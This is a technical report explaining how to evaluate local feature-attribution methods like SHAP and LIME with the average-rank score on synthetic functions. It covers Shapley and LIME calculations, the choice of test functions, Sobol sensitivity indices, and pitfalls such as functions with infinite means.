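# Testing local feature-attribution methods on synthetic functions with the average-rank score

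## What the test measures and where it came from

Feature-attribution methods, or explainers, explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. An explainer takes a trained model and one input and returns a number for each component of the input. This number, the component's attribution, represents how much the component contributed to the prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known explainers. People use them on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. That complexity also makes the attributions hard to check, because there is no independent record of what the model relied on. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, note that attribution has "no nontrivial objective ground truth".

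Synthetic data avoid this difficulty because the tester chooses which inputs matter. The tester writes a function that uses only a few of its inputs, generates data from it, trains a model on the data, and checks whether the explainer ranks those few inputs highest. The average-rank score is the mean of their ranks for each prediction. If two inputs matter, a perfect score is 1.5, the average of ranks 1 and 2, and higher scores are worse.

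### Models, instances and two kinds of importance

A regression model is a function $f$ that maps a vector of $d$ numbers to a single number. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, use a data set on building design in which the vector holds eight characteristics of a building and the model predicts its heating or cooling load. Each position in the vector is called a feature, and a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ whose prediction needs explaining is called an instance.

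Global importance describes how a feature affects a model's predictions across a whole data set, and local importance describes how it affects the prediction for a single instance. The two can disagree. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean zero and equal variance. Across the data, $x_1$ matters far more, since it produces nine tenths of the variance of the output. At the instance $(0.1,\,2)$, however, $x_2$ contributes 2 of the predicted 2.3. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) noted in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that globally important features may be unimportant locally, and vice versa.

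The average-rank test combines local and global feature importance. It scores local attributions against a list of the features that should rank highest, which usually comes from the synthetic function's formula and stays the same for every instance.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way of dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Here the members are features, and what they divide is the difference between the prediction for the instance and the average prediction. The calculation needs a value function $v$, a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in some subset $S$ have their values from the instance. Writing $D$ for the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

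$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ features. So $\phi_i$ is the change in output from adding feature $i$ after the features that precede it, averaged over all possible orderings.

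*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name and defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the values of the features in $S$. Computing that expectation properly requires the distribution of the missing features conditional on those in $S$. The usual shortcut is to assume the features are independent, fill in the missing values from each row of a background sample of data, and average the model's outputs. This assumption holds by construction when the designer of a synthetic test draws the features independently.

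Two features are enough to see the formula work. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean zero, and take the instance $(2,1)$, for which the model predicts 8. The value function has four entries:

| Features with their values from the instance | Expected output $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 8 |

Each of the two orders of arrival has weight one half, so

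$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(6-0)+\tfrac12(8-0)=7,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(8-6)=1.$$

The attributions add up to 8, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The product $x_1x_2$ equals 2 at this instance, and each feature gets half of it.

Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that, for a fixed value function, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The theorem does not specify which value function to use, so two explainers that both compute Shapley values can disagree.

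The sum runs over subsets, and their number doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets. When Mohammadi and colleagues timed a direct computation it took over 2,600 seconds at 22 features, and at 25 it had not finished after five hours. Most SHAP-style explainers estimate the values instead. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, does so by a weighted linear regression:

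$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d}\ \sum_{S\subseteq D}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The regression fits a constant $\phi_0$ and one number per feature so that, for any subset $S$, the constant plus the numbers of the features in $S$ is close to $v(S)$. The weight $\pi$ is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so implementations treat these as constraints: $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\varnothing)$, and $\phi_0$ plus all the feature numbers must equal the prediction. Among the other subsets, very small and very large ones have the most weight. With $d=20$, a subset of one feature has weight 0.05 and a subset of ten features about one millionth.

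In the two-feature example, both single-feature subsets have weight one half. The constraints are $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=8$, and the quantity to minimise is proportional to $(6-\phi_1)^2+(0-\phi_2)^2$. The solution is $\phi_1=7$ and $\phi_2=1$, as before.

That agreement is exact when the regression includes every subset of features. When there are many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the subsets, and sampling error can produce a small attribution for a feature the model doesn't use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, cautions that whether the result is correct also depends on the value function used to compute the regression's targets.

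### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), as described by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the instance and runs the model on each. It weights every copy by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$ is a width. It then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, and the linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

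Ribeiro and colleagues make the altered copies by deleting words from text or greying out patches of images. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes LIME's copies more generally as random draws from a density centred at the instance, which is the natural reading for a vector of numbers. The original method also limits the explanation to $K$ features. Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, selects them, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients. Every other feature gets exactly zero, so a tester who keeps this limit will have to handle ties when ranking.

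On the model $3x_1+x_1x_2$ at the instance $(2,1)$, a LIME-style explainer gives different numbers from SHAP. Moving away from the instance by $(h_1,h_2)$ changes the output to $8+4h_1+2h_2+h_1h_2$. With enough perturbed copies placed symmetrically around the instance, the fitted slopes are 4 and 2, whereas the Shapley values were 7 and 1. Both pairs are correct, because a Shapley value is a contribution measured from the average prediction, in units of the output, while a LIME coefficient of this sort is a rate of change.

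Comparing the sizes of such numbers across explainers would make little sense. Comparing how the explainers rank the features is more reasonable, and here both rank $x_1$ first. But the rankings can also differ. For the model $3x_1+x_2$ at $(0.1,\,2)$, the Shapley values are 0.3 and 2 while the slopes are 3 and 1, so the ranking is reversed. An average-rank comparison between SHAP and LIME therefore partly compares two definitions of importance.

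### The protocol in six steps

This report follows the version of the test in the appendix of Mohammadi and colleagues' paper and uses their settings as the example at each step.

1. Choose a function of $d$ features that uses only $k$ of them. The features in its formula are the relevant features; all others are irrelevant. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote four such functions, Functions 1 to 4 from here on, with $d=20$ and with $k$ equal to 2, 4, 4 and 3.
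2. Draw data. They drew 1,000 input vectors with independent Gaussian features and computed the response from the function.
3. Fit a model to the data. Theirs was a FANOVA Gaussian process, a probabilistic regression model that adds up terms for single features and terms for groups of features.
4. Pick a set of instances and run each explainer on the model's predictions for them.
5. For each instance, order all $d$ features by absolute attribution, give rank 1 to the largest, and take the mean of the ranks of the relevant features. This is the average rank of that instance.
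6. Summarise the scores over the instances, usually with one box plot per explainer and a line at the ideal value.

The number of instances in the original study is slightly uncertain, because the main text gives 500 while the appendix gives 1,000 explained samples in its first step and 500 in its last.

Step 3 is easy to overlook when reading the box plots. The list of relevant features describes the synthetic function, but the explainer has access only to the fitted model, which may differ from that function. If the model has learned a chance pattern in an irrelevant feature, an explainer that reports this faithfully will get a worse score than one that happens to miss it. In the 2018 study, Chen and colleagues judged from the error rate of their neural networks that it was safe to assume the networks had captured the important features and ignored the noise. A low error rate makes this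 likely, but a model can still include small effects of irrelevant features while losing very little accuracy. Those effects are enough to change a ranking whenever a relevant feature also has a small attribution.

The score also stays the same if the sign of every attribution is reversed, if all attributions are multiplied by ten, or if two relevant features swap ranks. It depends only on how many irrelevant features rank among or ahead of the relevant ones.

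### One instance through the ranking

Function 1 has $d=20$ features, of which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are relevant. Suppose an explainer returns the following attributions for one instance (the numbers are made up for the illustration):

| Feature | Status | Attribution | Absolute value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | relevant | −1.46 | 1.46 | 1 |
| $X_7$ | irrelevant | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2 |
| $X_{13}$ | irrelevant | −0.17 | 0.17 | 3 |
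| $X_1$ | relevant | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4 |
| the other 16 | irrelevant | between −0.10 and 0.10 | at most 0.10 | 5 to 20 |

With $R$ for the set of relevant features and $r_j(x)$ for the rank of feature $j$ at instance $x$, the score is

$$\bar r(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in R}r_j(x)=\frac{4+1}{2}=2.5.$$

The ideal score for $k=2$ is 1.5, and a random ordering of 20 features would score 10.5 on average. A score of 2.5 is therefore good but imperfect. $X_7$ and $X_{13}$ do not appear in the function, so their non-zero attributions are spurious, and both rank ahead of $X_1$.

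Without the absolute value in step 5, the score could penalize an explainer for correctly identifying a large negative effect. $X_2$ has by far the largest effect on this prediction, and that effect is negative. If the tester sorted the raw attributions from highest to lowest, $X_7$ would come first, $X_1$ second and $X_2$ last. The average rank would be $(2+20)/2=11$, which is worse than chance.

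The tester repeats the calculation for each remaining instance. Five hundred instances give 500 average ranks, which are the data for one box.

### From a median per data set to a mean per instance

The score comes from feature selection, the task of choosing which inputs a predictor should use. Feature selection is global, producing one ranking for a whole data set. Chen, Wainwright and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization*, tested their selection algorithm on three synthetic problems with ten features, three or four of them real and the rest noise. Since they knew which features were real, they could score an algorithm by the median rank it gave them, for which they gave $(k+1)/2$ as the best possible value (they write $m$ for $k$). They averaged the median rank over 100 repetitions and plotted it against sample sizes from 10 to 100. The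 plots showed how much data an algorithm needed to rank the real features first. On the two classification problems, their own method did so with fewer than 50 samples, while its competitors needed close to 100 or did not do so at any size tested.

A year later an overlapping group, again led by Jianbo Chen, applied the score to local explanations. Their 2018 paper introduced L2X, short for "learning to explain", a neural network that learns to pick out the most informative features for each instance. Chen and colleagues compared it with SHAP, LIME and several gradient-based explainers on four synthetic classification problems. They computed the median rank of the true features for each instance and drew box plots over 10,000 instances, with a dotted line at the optimum. Later papers use the same display, but with the mean rank instead of the median.

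Three of the four problems were variations on ones from the feature-selection literature. The fourth was new, and it shows why scoring had to move from the whole data set to individual instances. The value of $X_1$ comes from one of two clusters, and the cluster determines whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 generate the response. No single ranking of the ten features can be right for both halves of the data, so an explainer can do well only by changing its ranking from instance to instance. The tester has to change the list of relevant features for each instance too.

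Later work replaced the median with the mean. In *Unlocking the Game* (AAAI 2025), Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije computed the average rank of the influential features for each of 100 samples with ten features, then compared explainers by the mean and standard deviation of those averages. The paper on FANOVA Gaussian processes followed later that year, with 20 features and 500 instances. The version that Mohammadi and colleagues published at AAAI in 2026 keeps the box plots and the dotted line for the ideal rank, but how the score is computed is explained only in the appendix. The main text describes ranking features "by their assigned importance" and averaging across all instances, but doesn't mention absolute values, so someone working from it alone could easily build a different score.

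When the $k$ relevant features take ranks 1 to $k$, their median and mean rank both equal $(k+1)/2$, the ideal value. The median and mean are always equal when there are two relevant features, but they can differ widely when there are more. Suppose $k=4$ and an explainer gives the relevant features ranks 1, 2, 3 and 20, missing one of them completely. The median is still the ideal 2.5, while the mean is 6.5. An explainer scored by the median could therefore miss the same feature at every instance and still have a perfect box plot, so a result from the 2018 study and one from 2025 are not comparable even where the functions are similar.

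### The other "average rank"

Machine-learning papers also use "average rank" to mean something else. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Friedman test for comparing several classifiers over a number of data sets. That test ranks the methods themselves on each data set, with the best getting rank 1. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all the data sets. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, describe the Friedman test as the typical choice for such comparisons, though they criticise the follow-up test usually used with it.

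The attribution test ranks the features of one instance and averages the ranks of the relevant ones. Adding a fifth explainer to a study therefore doesn't change the scores of the other four, whereas adding a fifth method to a Friedman comparison can change the others' average ranks, because that comparison ranks the methods against each other.

The average-rank score is easy to confuse with the average rank in a Friedman test, because lower is better in both and the formulas look alike. For a synthetic function with four relevant features, the ideal average-rank score is 2.5. In a Friedman test of four methods with no real difference between them, each method's expected average rank is also $(4+1)/2=2.5$. A study can contain both measures if it scores each explainer on several functions, ranks the explainers on each function by that score, and then averages those ranks for a Friedman test.

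## Choosing the function and declaring which features matter

Before building a model, the tester must write down a function and list the features that count as relevant. Studies usually take this list from the formula, which works badly when a feature in the formula barely changes the output. A function with no finite average causes a worse problem, because Shapley values measure contributions relative to that average. Both problems occur in published functions, including one that a later study reprinted unchanged.

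### How many features, and where to put them

The chance average rank exceeds the ideal by

$$\frac{d+1}{2}-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{d-k}{2}.$$

The gap in average rank between a perfect explainer and a random one is eight with four relevant features out of 20, but only three with four out of ten, so good and mediocre explainers score closer together. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features, of which at most 16 are informative. In the three smaller sizes, every feature is informative. Those data work well enough for other measures, but an average-rank test on them would give every explainer a score of $(d+1)/2$, however it ranked the features.

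Adding irrelevant features makes the test harder for the explainer, but adding too many turns it mainly into a test of the model. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, hid between two and six relevant features among as many as 2,048, with 1,000 rows of data. A model trained on so few rows may never find the relevant features, in which case no explainer can recover them from it.

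In Functions 1 to 4, the relevant features always come first, so a sorting routine that breaks ties by column number will favour them. Passemiers and colleagues shuffled the columns for this reason. *Local MDI+* (2025), which introduces an explainer for tree-based models, instead picks the relevant features at random in each simulation.

### The functions in print

Mohammadi and colleagues give these four formulas, none with a noise term:

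| | Response $Y$ | Relevant features | Ideal average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | $X_1^2-0.5X_2^2+\sin(2\pi X_1)$ | $X_1,X_2$ | 1.5 |
| Function 2 | $e^{X_1}\tanh(X_2X_3)+e^{-\lvert X_4\rvert}\tanh(X_1X_2)+e^{X_1X_2}\sin(X_3X_4)$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ | 2.5 |
| Function 3 | $\sin(X_1)e^{X_2}+\cos(X_3X_4)\tanh(\pi X_1X_2)+e^{-(X_1^2+X_2^2)}\sin(\pi(X_3+X_4))$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ | 2.5 |
| Function 4 | $\exp(X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2-4)$ | $X_1,X_2,X_3$ | 2 |

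The appendix does not give the variance of the Gaussian features. The calculations below assume they are standard normal, with mean zero and variance one, unless otherwise noted.

The four functions in the L2X study by Chen and colleagues are classification problems with ten features. The formula gives an exponent $g$, and the probability of class 1 is $e^{g}/(1+e^{g})$:

| | Exponent $g$ | Relevant features |
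|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | $X_1,X_2$ |
| Orange skin | $X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Switch | orange skin on $X_2$ to $X_5$, or nonlinear additive on $X_6$ to $X_9$, depending on $X_1$ | $X_1$ and the four in use |

In XOR, class 1 is more likely when the two features have the same sign, and neither feature alone carries any information about the class. An earlier version of orange skin appears in the 2017 feature-selection paper, where Chen and colleagues required the sum of the four squares to lie between 9 and 16 for one class. Those points form a spherical shell, which presumably explains the name.

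An older choice for regression is Friedman's function,

$$Y=10\sin(\pi X_1X_2)+20(X_3-0.5)^2+10X_4+5X_5+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and the features are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Five features are relevant, and the tester can add as many irrelevant ones as desired. The data-generation code of a popular Python library, scikit-learn's *samples generator*, includes it under the name `make_friedman1`.

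### When the relevant set changes with the instance

For all these functions except the switch, the same list of relevant features applies to every instance. The switch function has two lists, and the L2X paper is inconsistent about when each applies. $X_1$ is drawn from one of two clusters, centred at 3 and −3. In the paper's definition of the data set, features 2 to 5 generate the response when $X_1$ comes from the cluster at 3, but a paragraph later the text lists features 1 to 5 as the true ones for the cluster at −3.

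Anyone rebuilding the test has to pick one version and use it both to generate the data and to score the explainers. If an explainer correctly put the five relevant features in the first five places, but the tester scored it against the other version's list, its average rank would be about 7, which is worse than the 5.5 expected from a random ordering.

The tester also has to decide whether the switching feature is relevant. Chen and colleagues count it, which makes $k=5$ for every instance. In *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)*, Adamczewski, Harder and Park (2020) built three switch functions in which an eleventh feature selects between two of the L2X formulas, each with separate features. When $X_{11}$ chooses between XOR and orange skin and is counted as relevant, XOR instances have three relevant features and orange skin instances have five. The ideal average rank is then 2 for the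 XOR instances and 3 for the others, so a single dotted line on the box plot would be wrong for one group. Using two branches with the same number of features avoids this problem.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) includes a much simpler switch, a function of eight uniform features that equals $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5>0.5$ and $x_1$ otherwise. The feature $x_2$ is relevant only when $x_5>0.5$.

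### Appearing in a formula and mattering

The nonlinear additive function shows how much these can differ. Its exponent is a sum of four terms, each using a different, independent feature, so its variance is the sum of the terms' variances. For a standard normal $X$, the variance of $\sin(2X)$ is $(1-e^{-8})/2$, almost exactly one half. Multiplying the sine by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000.

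The regression function in the 2017 paper has nearly the same terms, but its sine term has a coefficient of −2. The table compares the two functions.

| Feature | Term in 2018 | Variance | Share | Term in 2017 | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $-100\sin(2X_1)$ | 4,998.3 | 99.86% | $-2\sin(2X_1)$ | 2.00 | 25.0% |
| $X_2$ | $2\lvert X_2\rvert$ | 1.45 | 0.03% | $\max(X_2,0)$ | 0.34 | 4.3% |
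| $X_3$ | $X_3$ | 1.00 | 0.02% | $X_3$ | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| $X_4$ | $e^{-X_4}$ | 4.67 | 0.09% | $e^{-X_4}$ | 4.67 | 58.3% |

$X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ together account for about 0.14% of the variance of the exponent in the 2018 version and 75% in the 2017 version. Both papers count all four features as relevant.

The three weak features still matter little after the exponent is turned into a class probability. The sine term is larger than 10 in absolute value for about 94% of instances, while the other three terms add up to 3.2 on average. So $X_1$ nearly always determines the class by itself, and a classifier that ignored the other three features could still be right most of the time. An explainer that correctly reported this would give $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ only tiny attributions, and ranking them above the irrelevant features would depend on those tiny values.

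Adamczewski and colleagues reprint the function with the coefficient of −100 and describe its features as having "varied importance". They scored explainers by how well the features each one selected matched the true ones, with 100 as a perfect score. LIME scored 100 on XOR and on orange skin but 27.9 on this function. SHAP scored 93.2 on it, so the imbalance does not make every explainer fail, and the rapidly changing sine may also have lowered LIME's score. A tester who sees only the box plots cannot tell these causes apart.

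#### The total-effect index

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a function's inputs affect its output, has a standard way to measure how much a feature matters. The total-effect Sobol index of feature $i$ is

$$S_{Ti}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all features except $i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, after fixing every other feature. The index is zero only if the function does not depend on feature $i$, apart from cases with probability zero.

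There is also a first-order index, $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i])/\operatorname{Var}(f(X))$, which counts only what a feature does by itself. It would be a poor check on a declared set. The exponent of XOR gives both of its features a first-order index of 0 and a total-effect index of 1. A less extreme case is the Ishigami function, a benchmark in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019):

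$$f(x)=\sin x_1+7\sin^2x_2+0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1,$$

with inputs uniform on $[-\pi,\pi]$. The first-order index of $x_3$ is 0, but its total-effect index is 0.24, because $x_3$ changes how strongly $x_1$ acts.

The total-effect index is easy to estimate when the function is known. You draw several thousand instances and compute the output for each, then redraw only feature $i$ and compute the outputs again. The estimate is half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance. The R package *sensobol* (2021) does this, among other things, and *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) compares several estimators.

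For many of the functions above the indices follow from the formulas:

| Function | Total-effect indices of the relevant features, in order |
|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| Function 3 | 0.98, 0.73, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Nonlinear additive, 2018 (exponent) | 0.9986, 0.0003, 0.0002, 0.0009 |
| Additive regression, 2017 (without noise) | 0.25, 0.04, 0.12, 0.58 |
| Friedman (without noise) | 0.27, 0.27, 0.09, 0.35, 0.09 |

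The indices add up to more than one when features interact, because each feature in an interaction gets credit for all of it. Function 3 depends little on $X_3$ and $X_4$, which have indices of only 0.04, even though all four features appear in its formula at least twice.

Sobol's g-function, another benchmark from sensitivity analysis, makes the imbalance adjustable. It is the product over all features of

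$$\frac{|4x_i-2|+a_i}{1+a_i},$$

with features uniform on $[0,1]$, and a larger constant $a_i$ makes feature $i$ matter less. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) uses eight features with constants from 0 to 50. The total-effect index is 0.71 for the first feature and 0.0004 for the last, and yet a list read off the formula would include all eight.

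The index is an average over instances, so a feature with a high index can still have little effect on a particular prediction. A well-balanced function therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Functions with no finite mean

The table of indices omits functions 2 and 4 because, with standard normal features, they have no finite mean and their variance is therefore undefined.

Take Function 4 first. It is a product of three factors of the form $e^{X^2}$ and a constant. The mean of each factor is

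$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{X^2}\bigr]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{x^2}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{x^2/2}\,dx=\infty.$$

$e^{x^2}$ grows faster than the normal density falls off. The value function is an expected output, so it is infinite here unless the known features include all three relevant ones. The Shapley formula then involves subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, so Function 4 has no exact Shapley values under this value function.

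In Function 2, the factor $e^{X_1X_2}$ causes the problem. For a fixed $X_2$, averaging over $X_1$ gives $e^{X_2^2/2}$. Averaging that over $X_2$ cancels the exponential in the normal density and leaves the integral of a constant over the whole line, which is again infinite. So when only $X_3$ and $X_4$ are known, the function's last term has an infinite expectation, whose sign depends on that of $\sin(x_3x_4)$.

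Both results depend on the variance of the features, which the paper does not state. Function 4 has a finite mean if the variance is below 1/2, and Function 2 has one if it is below 1. "Gaussian" alone does not determine whether the exact Shapley values exist, although most readers would take it to mean standard normal.

Explainers will still return finite numbers for the Gaussian process that Mohammadi and colleagues fit to the data, because it is a different function from the one that generated the data and its predictions are bounded. But the tester can no longer compare those numbers with exact values for the true function.

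The data also become hard to learn from. The median output of Function 4 is about 0.2 and the 99.9th percentile is about 200,000. A sample of 1,000 rows should contain about one output that large, which alone makes the standard deviation about 6,300. Mohammadi and colleagues standardise the responses before fitting, which includes dividing by the standard deviation. Since 99% of outputs are below about 1,550, nearly all rows then lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A model can achieve a small squared error by fitting a few extreme rows and predicting a constant for the rest.

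Averages over a background sample are similarly fragile. If a tester ran an explainer on Function 4 itself with 100 background rows, a single row at the 99th percentile would add 15 to the average output, 75 times the median, so another background sample could give quite different attributions.

The same kind of exponent causes no such problem in the L2X study, because it sits inside a class probability. Outputs of 0.2 and 200,000 would become probabilities of 0.17 and 0.999995. A probability always has a finite mean and variance, whatever the exponent. Dropping the probability to turn orange skin from a classification task into a regression task creates the problem.

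### Inputs, coefficients, noise and correlation

The simplest repair is to bound the inputs. If the features of Function 4 are uniform on $[-1,1]$, its output stays between 0.02 and 0.37, and each relevant feature has a total-effect index of 0.37. Exact Shapley values now exist, while the formula and the declared set of relevant features remain the same.

*SCAN* (2026), a paper on additive neural networks, takes this approach. It uses 50 features, mostly uniform on $(0,1)$ or $(-1,1)$, and three formulas that draw on the first ten. The first formula, as printed, omits $x_6$, so only nine features are relevant. If a tester declared all of the first ten relevant, a perfect explainer would get an average rank of about 7.5 instead of the supposed ideal of 5.5.

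Bounded inputs are not enough if the function itself shoots up somewhere in their range. The third *SCAN* formula includes the term $1/(1+x_{10})$. With $x_{10}$ uniform on $(0,1)$ this is harmless, but on $(-1,1)$ its mean would be infinite. Conversely, normal inputs are fine for functions that grow slowly. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) uses normal inputs with

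$$4.5\sin(1.2x_1)+3.7\cos(0.8x_2x_3)+2x_1x_2-0.9\tanh(x_3)+0.6e^{-0.5x_2^2}+\sigma(1.5(x_1-x_3)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. Every term except $2x_1x_2$ is bounded, and a product of two normal variables has a finite mean and variance. Three of its five features are relevant.

The tester can usually balance an additive function by dividing each term by its standard deviation, since a term's variance grows with the square of its coefficient. Balancing the terms this way makes the features hard to put in order, because they are equally important. In an experiment with ten features, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) spaced the true coefficients evenly between a minimum and 1, then ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 instances. The rankings became less stable as the minimum rose from 0.4 to 0.8. This hardly matters for the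 average-rank score, since swapping two relevant features leaves the score unchanged.

Noise in the response does not change which features are relevant, but it gives the model more spurious patterns to fit. The noise's standard deviation means little without the scale of the function, so it is better to report the proportion of variance explained, $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, which *Local MDI+* uses. With noise of variance 1, this proportion is 0.89 for the 2017 regression function and 0.96 for Friedman's.

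Correlation between features is a more serious problem because it makes it unclear which features count as relevant. Passemiers and colleagues include a data set in which features influence one another and the response through a causal network. Some features cause the response, while others are only correlated with it through a shared cause. The data set has 7 relevant features if only the causes count and 81 if the correlated features count too, so the ideal average rank is either 4 or 41. With correlated features, the attributions also depend on the choice of value function. Independent features avoid both problems but are unlike most real data.

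A compromise is to make the correlation adjustable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates normal features with a common correlation $\rho$ and combines an additive part with the interaction part $x_1x_2+x_3x_4+0.8x_5x_6$. A second setting, $\tau$, controls the share of the variance that comes from interactions. At $\rho=0$ the two parts are uncorrelated and the additive share is exactly $1-\tau$, so the tester can start from this simple case and change one setting at a time. *Local MDI+* is more realistic because it takes its features from real data sets and simulates only the response.

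### Drawing functions at random

An explainer may do well on four hand-written functions because of some peculiarity of their formulas. A random generator can supply hundreds or thousands of functions instead. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) built thousands of random expressions with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) gives an algorithm for generating such expressions. The tester sets the total number of features, the number left unused, the amounts of nonlinearity and interaction, and how many features each interaction joins. The relevant set is determined automatically, since it consists of the features that the algorithm used.

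Sensitivity analysts generate test functions with the metafunction, which gives each input a curve picked at random from a list of ten and then adds some of the possible interactions. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators*, between 30% and 50% of the possible pairs interact. Every input gets a curve, so anyone using the metafunction for an average-rank test would have to add irrelevant features.

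Generators based on random causal graphs fit the test less well. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) draws such a graph, then picks some of its nodes as features and another as the response. A feature may then be a cause of the response, a consequence of it, or neither, and there is no formula to show which features are relevant. The paper uses SHAP values of a fitted model as the ground truth. This is suitable for training a network to predict SHAP values, as the paper does, but it would be circular in a comparison between SHAP and LIME.

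A random formula can be as unbalanced as a hand-written one. *InstaSHAP* (2025) generates polynomials with coefficients from a standard normal or a Laplace distribution, and scales the output to have variance one. About 8% of standard normal coefficients are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. A feature that appears only in a term with such a coefficient counts as relevant but has little effect on the output. So the tester should compute the total-effect indices of every generated function, discard or rescale any function with a very weak relevant feature, and publish the indices beside the declared set. This takes little computation. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) estimated reference indices for 500 random metafunctions with ten inputs each, though it used first-order indices, which can miss a feature that acts only through interactions.

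Rescaling a weak feature is better than moving it to the irrelevant list, where an explainer would lose points for correctly detecting its small effect. How weak is too weak depends on the model. *Metamodel construction for sensitivity analysis* (2017) targets terms with a Sobol index above 0.0001, but all three weak features of the L2X additive function would pass that threshold. The total-effect index suggests a stricter one. A model that ignores feature $i$ must leave at least a fraction $S_{Ti}$ of the function's variance unexplained, so a fitted model that leaves less must be using the feature. To pass this test, the model would have to explain more than 96% of the variance for $X_3$ in Function 3, and more than 99.98% for $X_3$ in the exponent of the L2X additive function.

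## Fitting the model and running the explainers

The fitted model may differ from the function that generated the data, so Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The first, which we can call data truth, is the set of features responsible for the response in the data. The second, model truth, is the set of features that influence the model's predictions, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. An explainer should report model truth, but the average-rank score measures the explainer's output against data truth.

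### The true function, a handcrafted model or a trained one

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to skip training and pass the formula to the explainer as if it were a trained model. Any spurious attribution must then come from the explainer. Exact Shapley values also take little compute, because irrelevant features never change the output and so drop out of the calculation. A function with four relevant features needs 16 subsets instead of 1,048,576. The tester can then compare an explainer's estimates with the exact values. This comparison doesn't work for Functions 2 and 4 with standard normal inputs, because their outputs have no finite mean. Passing the formula directly also doesn't work for explainers that need a model's internal parts, such as DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers of a neural network.

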